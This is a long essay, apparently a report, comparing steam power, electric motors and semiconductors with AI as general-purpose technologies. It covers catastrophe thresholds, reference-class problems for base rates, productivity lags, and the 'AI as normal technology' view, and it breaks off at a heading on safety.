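# Steam engines, semiconductors and advanced AI: what past technological revolutions suggest about the risk of catastrophe

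## What general-purpose technologies are and what counts as a catastrophe

A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples, and many economists now include artificial intelligence (AI). Writers on the dangers of AI disagree about what this history suggests. Some find it reassuring because humanity survived the arrival of steam and semiconductors and grew far richer. Others think AI is better compared with the arrival of farming or industry, which changed nearly everything about how people lived. Still others think no earlier technology is similar enough to AI to be a useful guide. Much of the disagreement depends on which past cases a writer compares AI with and how bad an outcome must be before the writer calls it a catastrophe.

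### The criteria, applied to steam, semiconductors and AI

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg established the term in economics with a 1995 article, "General purpose technologies: 'Engines of growth'?". Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) summarise its three criteria in *Artificial Intelligence’s New Clothes?*. General applicability means that many different industries use the technology as an input. Technological dynamism means that it keeps getting better or cheaper fast. Innovational complementarities are the inventions that it makes possible, or worth attempting, in the industries that use it. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb distinguish these technologies from merely useful ones by the resulting feedback loop. A better engine or chip makes its users' research more productive, and their inventions give the makers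 a reason to improve it again.

Steam power qualifies as a general-purpose technology, though its effect on productivity took most of a century to peak. The early engines burned huge amounts of coal, according to The Economist's *The AI boom*, and were used mainly to pump water out of mines. Engineers improved them over generations until steam drove mills, locomotives and ships. The railway is the clearest example of an invention that complemented steam. Scholars disagree about what exactly steam supplied to its users. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg said it was rotary motion. Historians objected that the first engines moved back and forth, and that craftsmen had known for centuries how to convert one motion into the other. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, side with the historians and mention another candidate, power that does not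 depend on location.

Semiconductors are materials, mainly silicon, whose conductivity engineers can control finely enough to put billions of switches on one chip. Cars, telephones, hospital scanners and missiles contain these chips. For decades manufacturers doubled the number of switches on a chip about every two years, a pace that steam never approached. Chips also contribute unusually directly to their own improvement, because engineers design new chips on computers that run on the old ones.

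Views on whether AI is a general-purpose technology have changed over time. In 2021 Vannuccini and Prytkova called the label premature; the systems they considered mostly did one task each. In February 2023 The Economist was already willing to apply all three criteria to AI. Later that year *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text), still found the label hard to defend, because few domains used such models widely and nobody could yet tell what their spillovers would be. The first reason no longer holds. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI has all three properties, citing applications in nearly every sector, steady gains from computing power, algorithms and data, and complementary inventions in fields from medicine to manufacturing. The argument is qualitative and is weakest on complementary inventions, which are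 also the hardest to observe early because a firm can adopt a tool long before it invents anything with it.

Vannuccini and Prytkova also argue that AI is not a single technology, an objection that better models would not resolve. AI consists of algorithms, computing hardware, data and a structured problem to work on, each with its own suppliers and rules, so it looks more like a large technical system, such as a telecommunications network. Bekar and colleagues answer a similar objection about electricity by treating a general-purpose technology as an evolving body of knowledge that nearly always involves many devices. Electricity needed alternators, transformers and transmission lines, and none of these was the one critical invention. If that reply works for electricity, it probably works for AI too. But it does not establish where one technology ends and the next begins. Agrawal and colleagues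 leave open whether AI is a new general-purpose technology, an extension of the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s, an aspect of data science, or not a general-purpose technology at all.

### The list of 24 technologies

*Economic Transformations* (2005), by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, contains the best-known catalogue of general-purpose technologies, with 24 entries covering all of history. The list starts with the domestication of plants and of animals and the smelting of ore, continues through the wheel, writing, bronze, iron and the water wheel, and ends with the computer, the Internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology. It includes steam and electricity, and also three ways of organising work: the factory system, mass production and lean production, the method of manufacturing with minimal stocks that Japanese carmakers developed.

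People are often surprised to see the three-masted sailing ship listed as a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues justify including it with six characteristics, which they prefer to a short definition. A general-purpose technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies and enables others downstream, some of which transform society and politics. It also has no close substitute, has many uses, and starts out crude. The ship combined square, lateen and triangular sails with a stronger hull, and it improved along with navigation and charts. Joint-stock companies and marine insurance developed to finance its voyages. Until the iron steamship arrived, nothing else could carry cargo across an ocean at that scale.

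However, it had few distinct uses, so the same economists offer two definitions. The narrower one requires a technology to have many uses across the economy. The broader one requires only that it be widely used, and so includes the ship, the railway and the printing press.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr was not wholly persuaded by *Economic Transformations*. In his review, Mokyr (2006) asked why the wheel should count as a general-purpose technology when the pulley, the lever and the ball-bearing do not, and pointed out that almost every mechanical device uses screws. He also questioned whether "factory production" is a technique at all. Bekar and colleagues later replied that the screw has close substitutes, which is a fair answer for screws but less obviously one for levers. They concede that technologies lie on a continuum and that their category covers one end of it, with doubtful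 cases at the border.

It is harder to tell when a technology does not qualify. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas examined American patents in 2004 and concluded that electricity failed the test, because later inventors in other fields cited electrical patents less than chemical ones. Bekar and colleagues reply that someone who patents a washing machine has no need to cite electricity, which is surely right. But they also argue that evidence can hardly ever rule a technology out, though it can show that one belongs. A category defined this way tends to grow. Other scholars use stricter standards and recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution began.

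Neither the criteria nor the six characteristics concern harm. Bekar and colleagues list the system for transporting slaves from West Africa to the colonies, and European colonialism itself, alongside marine insurance among the things that the three-masted ship made possible. This is reasonable in a theory of growth, but it means that a technology can qualify even if it was not safe. The definition does not require an upheaval either. These economists include lasers, which fitted into the existing economy with little disruption.

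### Revolutions in the whole way of life

Some changes are larger than anything electricity did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, sort the possible effects of AI into three levels, each with a historical counterpart. All of them involve what they call practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it has. *Narrowly transformative AI* would bring such change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to war. *Transformative AI* would bring it to most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. *Radically transformative AI* would also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends that had seemed permanent, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. (The terms need care. Holden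 Karnofsky, writing in 2016, had used plain "transformative AI" for the scale of those revolutions.)

They rank industry above electricity partly because of a graph of world economic output and war-making capacity, a measure of destructive power, over some four thousand years. Both lines turn sharply upward with the industrial revolution, and no single later technology had so broad an effect on the two measures together. They base the farming revolution's rank on a different change, the shift from bands of hunter-gatherers to large settled societies.

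No single machine caused either revolution. According to Mokyr's account of their book, even Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar regard steam as a relatively minor factor in the industrial revolution up to 1830. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone attribute both revolutions to clusters of technologies interacting with social conditions. They suggest that AI might be an exception because it is a method that produces a whole cluster by itself. They wrote before the chatbot ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they offered the levels as possibilities rather than forecasts. They leave open whether the lower levels must come first. If not, people could face a radical transformation without the warning that a milder one would have given.

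The levels measure how broad and how extreme a change is, not how bad it is. Nuclear weapons are at the lowest level and are missing from the list of 24, yet they are the obvious candidate for a technology that could kill a large share of humanity.

### Global and existential catastrophe

Researchers have proposed different thresholds for a global catastrophe. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković deliberately left the boundary loose but said that ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of economic loss would count. A 2016 report by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, also called *Global Catastrophic Risks*, set the threshold at the death of about a tenth of the world's population, or comparable damage. A tenth of today's population is more than 800 million people. The choice of threshold affects which past events qualify. The Second World War, which killed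 about 3 per cent of humanity, meets the 2008 threshold but not the 2016 one. In this report, a *global catastrophe* is an event that kills about a tenth of humanity or does comparable damage worldwide.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The idea goes back to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, and Toby Ord gave a similar definition in *The Precipice* (2020). The loss of potential could come from a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or from a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. A plague that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. Permanence is hard to judge, because no one living through a collapse could be certain that it was final. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on these risks used countable thresholds instead, defining a catastrophe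 as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

A catastrophe threshold set for the whole species can miss the destruction of a society. Columbus reached Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, in 1492 with a three-masted flagship. Historians disagree widely about how many Taíno lived there. Spanish officials counted about 26,000 in 1514, after two decades of war, forced labour and hunger. Smallpox came soon afterwards, and in the 1540s the chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo doubted that 500 were left. Taíno ancestry survives in the Caribbean, but their society on the island had gone. Even if a million people died, that was about 0.2 per cent of the world's population at the time, far below a threshold of a tenth. (The toll for the Americas as a whole was much larger and is a separate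 question.) It may therefore be true both that humanity has survived every technology so far and that new technology has destroyed whole societies.

### What a historical analogy can show

Comparisons of this kind already influence policy. RAND observes, in introducing a study of four earlier cases of technology governance, that people justify proposed models for governing AI by saying what AI is like. But an analogy can serve several purposes, and evidence that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

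A historical comparison can serve as a *causal model*. Factories gained most from electricity after engineers gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work, instead of crowding them around a central drive shaft. Someone who expects offices to need a similar rearrangement before they gain much from AI is claiming that the same mechanism operates in both cases. The claim fails if the mechanism is absent, for instance if AI systems can do most of the rearranging. Agrawal and colleagues caution that general-purpose technologies all need follow-on invention but do different things. Steam supplied power, the internet supplied communication and, in their account, AI supplies prediction. A comparison between them may therefore hold for how they spread and for little else.

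History can also supply a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases. For example, someone might count how many of the 24 technologies led to a global catastrophe and use that share as the probability for the next one. This method needs a complete list, a clearly defined outcome, a rule for deciding which technology caused what, and a new case that resembles the old ones in whatever produced the outcome. The disagreements over screws and sailing ships suggest that even the list is uncertain.

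One case is enough to prove that something can happen. The atomic bombs of 1945 showed that a single new device could destroy a city. On Hispaniola, the arrival of people with stronger technology ended a society that had done nothing to provoke it. But one case is almost no guide to how likely such an outcome is. Concluding that something cannot happen because it never has is even less reliable, since the means may not have existed before.

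Base rates also run into the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn described in 1866. A reference class is the set of past cases used to predict a new one, and every case belongs to many such sets. An insurer may class the same customer as a man of fifty, a smoker or a mountaineer, and each class has a different death rate. AI belongs among the general-purpose technologies, perhaps among the revolutions in the whole way of life (of which there have been two), and, if some of its critics are right, among the technologies that can cause mass death. The rate of disaster differs greatly between these classes. A smaller class may resemble AI more closely but gives a less stable rate, and statistics has no rule for trading one for the other. To defend a choice of class, a forecaster has to argue about which features of a technology make it dangerous, which is the kind of causal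 argument that using base rates was supposed to avoid.

The main views of AI differ on this choice. The first is that AI is another general-purpose technology, a possible rival to steam, electricity and computing whose full economic effect will take time (IMF, 2025). The second is that AI belongs with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, considers the closest parallel if AI ends up replacing human labour in most domains. The third is that AI is unlike any earlier technology, described in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) as a break after which familiar laws, trends and tools of governance could quickly become obsolete. Supporters of these views disagree about whether any earlier technology was catastrophic, what humanity's survival so far can prove about the next one, and how well people foresaw and corrected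 the dangers they created.

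## How steam power and semiconductors spread through the economy

The view that AI is one more general-purpose technology relies heavily on a pattern that economic historians have found in steam, electricity and computing. Each was expensive at first and had only one or two good uses, then spread as it became cheaper. National productivity rose decades later, after firms had rebuilt mills, factories or offices around the new technology. A technology that spreads this slowly also seems to give people more time to notice its harms.

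### Steam, from the mine pump to the steamship

In 1712, Thomas Newcomen built the first steam engine known to have worked commercially, at a coal mine near Dudley in the English Midlands. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The piston pulled one end of a rocking beam, and the other end worked a pump. Miners could now follow coal below the water table without paying for teams of horses to drain the pit. But the cylinder had to be heated and cooled on every stroke, which wasted most of the heat. Such engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, according to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004). Hardly anyone except coal mine owners could afford to run them.

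In 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser, a second vessel that stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot. It cut coal consumption to about 12.5 pounds per horsepower-hour and made the engine worth buying where coal was expensive, such as in the tin and copper mines of Cornwall. The engine was still a pump, but in 1781 Watt patented a set of gears that turned the beam's rocking into rotation (a rival held the patent on using a crank). Within a few years steam engines were driving the machinery of cotton mills, and a mill with an engine no longer needed a river for power.

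Most mill owners kept using water power, which was cheap and still growing. Steam power in a Manchester textile mill cost about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830. Crafts gives British capacity in 1760 as 5,000 horsepower of steam and 70,000 of water. The two drew level only in 1830, at 165,000 each. Water power kept expanding until about 1870, when steam had nine times its capacity. In the United States, which had more good rivers, steam did not become cheaper than water in most places until the 1850s. It overtook water in the 1860s, and in 1869 American factories had about 1.22 million horsepower of steam and 1.13 million of water.

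The cost of steam power had been at a standstill, but it fell once engines began to use high-pressure steam. Watt's engines used low-pressure steam and relied on a vacuum on the other side of the piston. High-pressure steam pushes much harder and does more work as it expands. Arthur Woolf and other Cornish engineers were using high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century, and by the early 1830s these engines were saving coal worth £84,300 a year. Lancashire mill owners did not adopt them at first because their coal was cheap, they needed very steady power, and the new engines cost more to install. They changed their minds after the invention of a better boiler in the early 1840s, although boiler explosions remained a danger. Consumption fell to about 5 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour by mid-century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth century. The annual cost of a horsepower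 fell to about £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

High-pressure engines could also be small enough to move under their own power. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and Britain had about 7,000 miles of track by the early 1850s. By 1855, the capital invested in railways equalled 30 per cent of a year's national output. Trains ran about 60 million miles a year in the early 1850s and more than 400 million by 1910.

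Steam took longer to spread to ships because a ship has to carry its own fuel. On a long voyage, the coal left too little room for paying cargo. The first ships to cross the Atlantic under continuous steam, in 1838, burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. That rate had halved by the early 1850s and halved again by 1870, when the longest profitable voyage was about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s, with more efficient engines and light steel hulls, steamships could profitably sail from Britain to California or the Far East.

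Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farming and most services used almost none. Crafts attributes this mainly to the cost of low-pressure steam. According to The Economist, the economic historian Robert Allen puts more weight on a shortage of capital for plants and machines, which eased only as factory owners reinvested their profits. The two explanations are compatible, since expensive engines are a bigger obstacle when capital is scarce.

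### Growth accounting and steam's measured contribution

Growth accounting divides economic growth into the parts contributed by labour, capital and improvements in technology. If $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital and $L$ is labour, then

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} = s_K\frac{\Delta K}{K} + s_L\frac{\Delta L}{L} + \frac{\Delta A}{A}$$

Here $\Delta$ means the change over a year, and $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. The last term is the growth of total factor productivity, the efficiency with which an economy turns capital and labour into output. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they measure everything else and treat the remainder as technological improvement. The remainder therefore also includes measurement errors and any other cause of greater efficiency. For example, British output grew by 2.4 per cent a year between 1831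 and 1873. Crafts attributes 0.90 percentage points of that to capital and 0.75 to labour, which leaves 0.75 for productivity.

The effect of one technology depends on how big its sector is as well as how fast it improves. A sector that produces 1 per cent of output and becomes 4 per cent more efficient each year adds only 0.04 points to national growth (0.01 × 4). A technology also contributes by giving workers more equipment. Its contribution to the growth of labour productivity, meaning output per worker, is therefore

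$$(\text{income share} \times \text{growth of its capital per worker}) + (\text{output share} \times \text{growth of its efficiency})$$

British railways show how much a technology's contribution to growth depends on the size of its industry. Between 1830 and 1850 railway capital per worker grew by 22.8 per cent a year, but railway profits were only 0.6 per cent of national income, so this added just 0.14 percentage points to annual growth. Greater efficiency added another 0.02. In the next two decades railway capital per worker grew only about a quarter as fast, yet the railways' total contribution rose from 0.16 to 0.26 points because they were now a substantial part of the economy and their efficiency was improving faster.

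Crafts made the same calculation for engines in factories and mines and for steamships. The table gives his estimates, in percentage points a year, of how much each added to British labour productivity growth.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
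| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam added almost nothing to British productivity during the decades usually called the Industrial Revolution. Its contribution to productivity growth peaked in 1850–70 at less than half a percentage point a year, mostly from railways. Crafts concludes that steam's contribution was never large enough to explain nineteenth-century British growth by itself.

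The table is more reliable on the timing of steam's contribution than on its size. The size depends partly on which steam technologies one counts. An earlier version of the study, Crafts (2003), left out steamships and arrived at 0.21 for 1870–1910 instead of 0.31. The size also depends on what people would have done without steam. Robert Fogel, who studied American railways, argued that investors would have put their money into something else and earned a normal return, so only the efficiency gains should count. That would cut the 1850–70 figure roughly in half, to 0.21.

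Spillovers, which are benefits to firms that did not pay for them, would instead raise the estimates, but Crafts does not measure them. They were probably tiny before 1850. Inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and canals had already allowed Manchester and Birmingham to grow into industrial cities. Later, steadier engines and cheap shipping may have helped manufacturers to concentrate in large centres and specialise. Most of the increase in the estimates would therefore come after 1850, which would strengthen the conclusion that steam's effect came late.

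### Why factories had to be rebuilt for electricity

Electric motors are the best-studied case of a technology that brought modest gains until its users reorganised their work around it. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) compared them with the computers of his time. He found that in 1899 electricity lit only 3 per cent of American homes, and motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 per cent.

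In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this arrangement. The whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were working. A broken shaft could stop an entire room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. The belts also spread grease and dust, blocked the light, and left no room for overhead cranes.

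Early buyers of electric motors kept all of this and replaced only the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The next arrangement, known as group drive, gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. It typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so the saving came to less than 1 per cent of total cost.

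The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, move them when the product changed, and use cranes wherever they liked. In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were enthusiasts speaking at technical meetings, so the typical gain may have been smaller. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

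Engineers already understood these advantages in 1901, but most factories took another twenty years to change. The main reason, according to David and Wright (1999) in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, was that existing factories still worked. Scrapping a usable building and its machinery to save a little on power made no financial sense, and putting new motors into an old building brought only part of the benefit. Electricity also had to become cheaper, which happened after about 1914 as regional power companies built large stations and connected them. According to figures compiled by Atack and Bateman in *Power in manufacturing*, factories ran most of their motor capacity on electricity they generated themselves in 1909. By 1919 they were buying the power for more than half of it.

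Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. Over the same decade, the share of factory power that came from electricity rose from just over 50 per cent to nearly 80. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

Richard Langlois, an economist quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), thinks America's willingness to let new firms and methods displace old ones explains gains this broad better than electricity does. David and Wright draw nearly the opposite conclusion, taking the breadth of the gains as a sign of a common force. Their stronger evidence is that capital became more productive in the industries that electrified more. But they think electricity was only one of the causes. War and then legislation had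 ended mass immigration from Europe, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to reorganise work just when motors made it easier. It is hard to say how much of the jump would have happened with only one of these changes.

### Semiconductors, from the transistor to the office computer

Early electronic computers used vacuum tubes, glass devices that controlled a current with a hot filament. ENIAC, which American engineers completed in 1945, had about 18,000 of them. Tubes were bulky, used a lot of power and burned out. In December 1947 researchers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, demonstrated the transistor, which did the same job in a small piece of solid semiconductor. Transistors reduced the size and power consumption of electronics before they reduced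 the price, so many early customers were makers of small devices such as hearing aids and portable radios.

Transistors did little to reduce the labour of connecting a computer's many thousands of components, which workers still had to join by hand. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments in 1958 and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor in 1959 separately found ways to make several components in one piece of semiconductor, which is called an integrated circuit, or chip. Noyce's version also formed the connections on the chip itself, which suited mass production.

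The first chips were too expensive for ordinary customers. The American military and space programmes bought them because weight and reliability mattered more than price in a missile or a spacecraft. The most important early projects were the guidance computers for the Minuteman II nuclear missile and the Apollo spacecraft. In a 1971 history of the industry, the economist John Tilton reported that in 1962 the government bought every integrated circuit that American firms produced, at an average price of about $50. By 1968 the price was just over $2, and the government's share had fallen to 37 per cent. These early orders paid for the experience that made chips cheap enough for commercial computers.

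In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild, explained that putting more components on a chip spread the cost of making it over more of them, but also raised the risk that one defect would ruin the whole chip. The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been doubling about every year. Moore expected this to continue for a decade, and in 1975 he lowered the expected rate to a doubling every two years. This forecast became known as Moore's law. By contrast, the annual cost of a horsepower of steam halved only about every fifty years between 1760 and 1910, according to Crafts's figures.

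Cheaper components made it practical to put a computer's entire central processor on one chip. Intel did this commercially in 1971 with a chip of about 2,300 transistors for a Japanese calculator company. But software determined what the chip did, so a manufacturer could sell the same design to makers of tills, traffic lights and, a few years later, personal computers.

By the 1980s American firms had bought huge numbers of computers, yet productivity was growing slowly. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The puzzle became known as Solow's paradox. David's study of electric motors was partly a reply to it. He suggested that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos.

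Crafts argues instead that computers' contribution was visible in the productivity statistics all along. He thinks the puzzle is why people expected so much so soon. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel's estimates, which he uses, cover information and communications technology, including software and telecoms equipment as well as computers. They show that this technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. That was half of the total growth, and more than steam had added at its peak. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) had already compared steam, electricity and computing by a single method and found that computing's contribution before 1995 was relatively large.

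The two replies are largely compatible, because computers could add a respectable amount to productivity while most of their potential still depended on reorganising offices and supply chains. The larger gain came in 1996–2001, when American labour productivity grew by 2.43 per cent a year, compared with 1.36 per cent in 1974–90. The contribution of information technology rose from 0.68 to 1.79 points between the two periods, enough to account for the whole acceleration. The comparison with steam slightly favours computing, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality and Crafts could not do this fully for engines. He estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to the figure for computing, too little to reverse the ranking.

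From about 2004 American productivity growth fell back to roughly half its rate during the boom. John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, showed in 2014 that the slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008 and was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. This suggests that firms had already completed the most valuable reorganisation, at least for the computers they had. Other economists blame the sluggish growth after the crisis on weak demand. Robert Gordon argues that inventions as useful as electric light and running water have become harder to find, one of the views described in *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025).

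Steam added less to productivity in any one year than information technology did, but its contribution lasted much longer. Adding up the annual figures gives a rough total of about 25 points of extra productivity from steam in Britain over the 80 years from 1830 to 1910, and about 27 points from information technology in the United States over the 28 years from 1974 to 2001.

### The three lags compared

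The usual conclusion is that the delays are getting shorter. Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and he thinks computing brought benefits quite fast. The length of each delay depends on the starting date, so the table gives two for each technology. The later date is when the version that made wide use practical appeared.

| | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (United States) | Semiconductors (United States) |
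|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Faraday's discovery of how to generate current, 1831 | Transistor, 1947 |
| Practical version | Watt's patent, 1769 | First commercial power stations, 1882 | Integrated circuit, 1958 |
| Start of the largest measured gain | About 1850 | About 1919 | About 1996 |
| Lag from the early version | About 140 years | About 90 years | About 50 years |
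| Lag from the practical version | About 80 years | About 40 years | About 40 years |
| What had to change first | High-pressure boilers, a railway network | Factory layout, regional power supply | Cheap chips and software, office routines |

The lag shrinks with each technology if it is measured from the early versions. If it is measured from the practical versions, it halves between steam and electricity and then stays about the same for computing. Kishtainy infers from the speed and size of computing's gains that societies have become better at using new technologies. That is clearly right compared with steam but doubtful compared with electricity, at least judging by the lag alone. Three cases are also too few to establish a trend.

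These lags also measure only the time until a technology raised the productivity of a whole economy. People can put it to other uses much sooner. Chips were guiding nuclear missiles in the 1960s, about thirty years before they produced a productivity boom. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamship belonging to the East India Company, fought in China in 1841, when steam was still too expensive for most long-distance cargo. Armed forces will pay for performance that is too expensive for factory owners, and they can use a technology before businesses have reorganized around it. So a long economic lag does not show that people will have as long to prepare for a technology's dangers.

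### The invention of a method of invention

Steam contributed little before 1830, but Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which raised the rate of technological progress in the long run. The phrase goes back to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who in 1925 called this the greatest invention of the nineteenth century. Kishtainy explains it as finding ways to turn scientific knowledge into useful products.

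The methods engineers used to improve the steam engine developed over time. Watt began by investigating why a model of Newcomen's engine used so much steam, and he found out through experiments where the heat was going. From 1811 Cornish mine managers published regular reports on how much water each engine lifted per bushel of coal, which let engineers compare designs and copy the best. After 1850, when physicists had worked out a theory of heat, engineers understood why high pressure saved fuel and put much more effort into raising it.

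A new method of this kind can matter a great deal and still have little visible effect at first. Crafts estimates that total factor productivity in Britain did not grow between 1760 and 1780, then grew by 0.3 per cent a year until 1831 and by 0.75 per cent a year for several decades afterwards. These rates would have seemed unimpressive at the time, but efficiency doubles in about 230 years at 0.3 per cent and in a little over 90 years at 0.75 per cent.

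The argument is plausible but hard to test. Nobody has a direct measure of how good a society is at inventing, so the evidence is mostly that progress sped up and continued. Better schooling, larger markets or secure property could have had some of the same effect. By the same estimates, British productivity growth was also close to zero between 1899 and 1913, although Crafts warns that choosing particular end years exaggerates this fall.

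Growth accounting is poorly suited to distinguishing a new method of invention from an ordinary useful tool. If a better way of inventing leads to improved dyes, steel and fertilisers, growth accounting attributes the gains to the chemical and steel industries rather than to the method. Crafts thinks AI might raise the productivity of research in this way and so become the basis of a fourth industrial revolution. In that case, AI's measured contribution could stay small for years even if its eventual effect were very large.

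## The view that AI is one more general-purpose technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known recent case for comparing AI with steam, electricity and computing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades and argue that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not mean that AI is unimportant. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan said AI may prove as important as electricity or the industrial revolutions. Their disagreement with people who expect an upheaval is therefore mainly about how fast it will come and who will be in control,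 and less about how much will eventually change.

### Four stages, each with its own pace

Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of sudden upheaval confuse better AI with wider use of AI. They separate the two using a standard theory of how innovations spread. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. Individuals and firms then decide whether to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt to them. The table is based on Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference.

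| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of ability) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of whether it helps professionals | Unreliability, and the last steps to a working product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys of users | Time to learn, safety |
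| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganisation, laws and customs |

Progress at the first stage does not necessarily lead to progress at the second. OpenAI's GPT-4 model, released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam. But the exam mostly tests how well candidates remember and apply the law, whereas much of a lawyer's hardest work, such as preparing a filing, has no single right answer.

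A useful product also has to be reliable, and making it reliable can take much longer than making it capable. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. This took more than two decades because developers could not safely expand the trials any faster. Because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, developers may have to repeat the loop in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

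Even a product that reaches everyone overnight has little effect until people change what they do. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives an example. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which selected the model automatically. The episode supports the distinction between access and use, and it also shows that a company can sometimes remove a barrier to use with one change to a product.

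Adaptation tends to be slowest because it often needs many people to act together. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need comparable changes. They cite air traffic control as an example of how badly adaptation can go, since it still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it are plain. Laws can also speed up adaptation. An American statute of 2000 gave electronic signatures legal force, which helped people trust online commerce.

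Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because developers would still have to learn from use, and use would still grow slowly. When interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they called the reaction strange. They wrote that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view. This makes the view harder to refute than ordinary doubts about what AI can do, since only evidence about how AI is used can test it.

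Narayanan and Kapoor expect work to change gradually too. Once a machine can do a task, it becomes cheap, and people move to the tasks that remain. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections now show radiology growing for decades, and Narayanan points out that nobody has explained this by identifying an ability at which radiologists beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. He and Kapoor expect a growing share of work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it.

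### Safety as a brake

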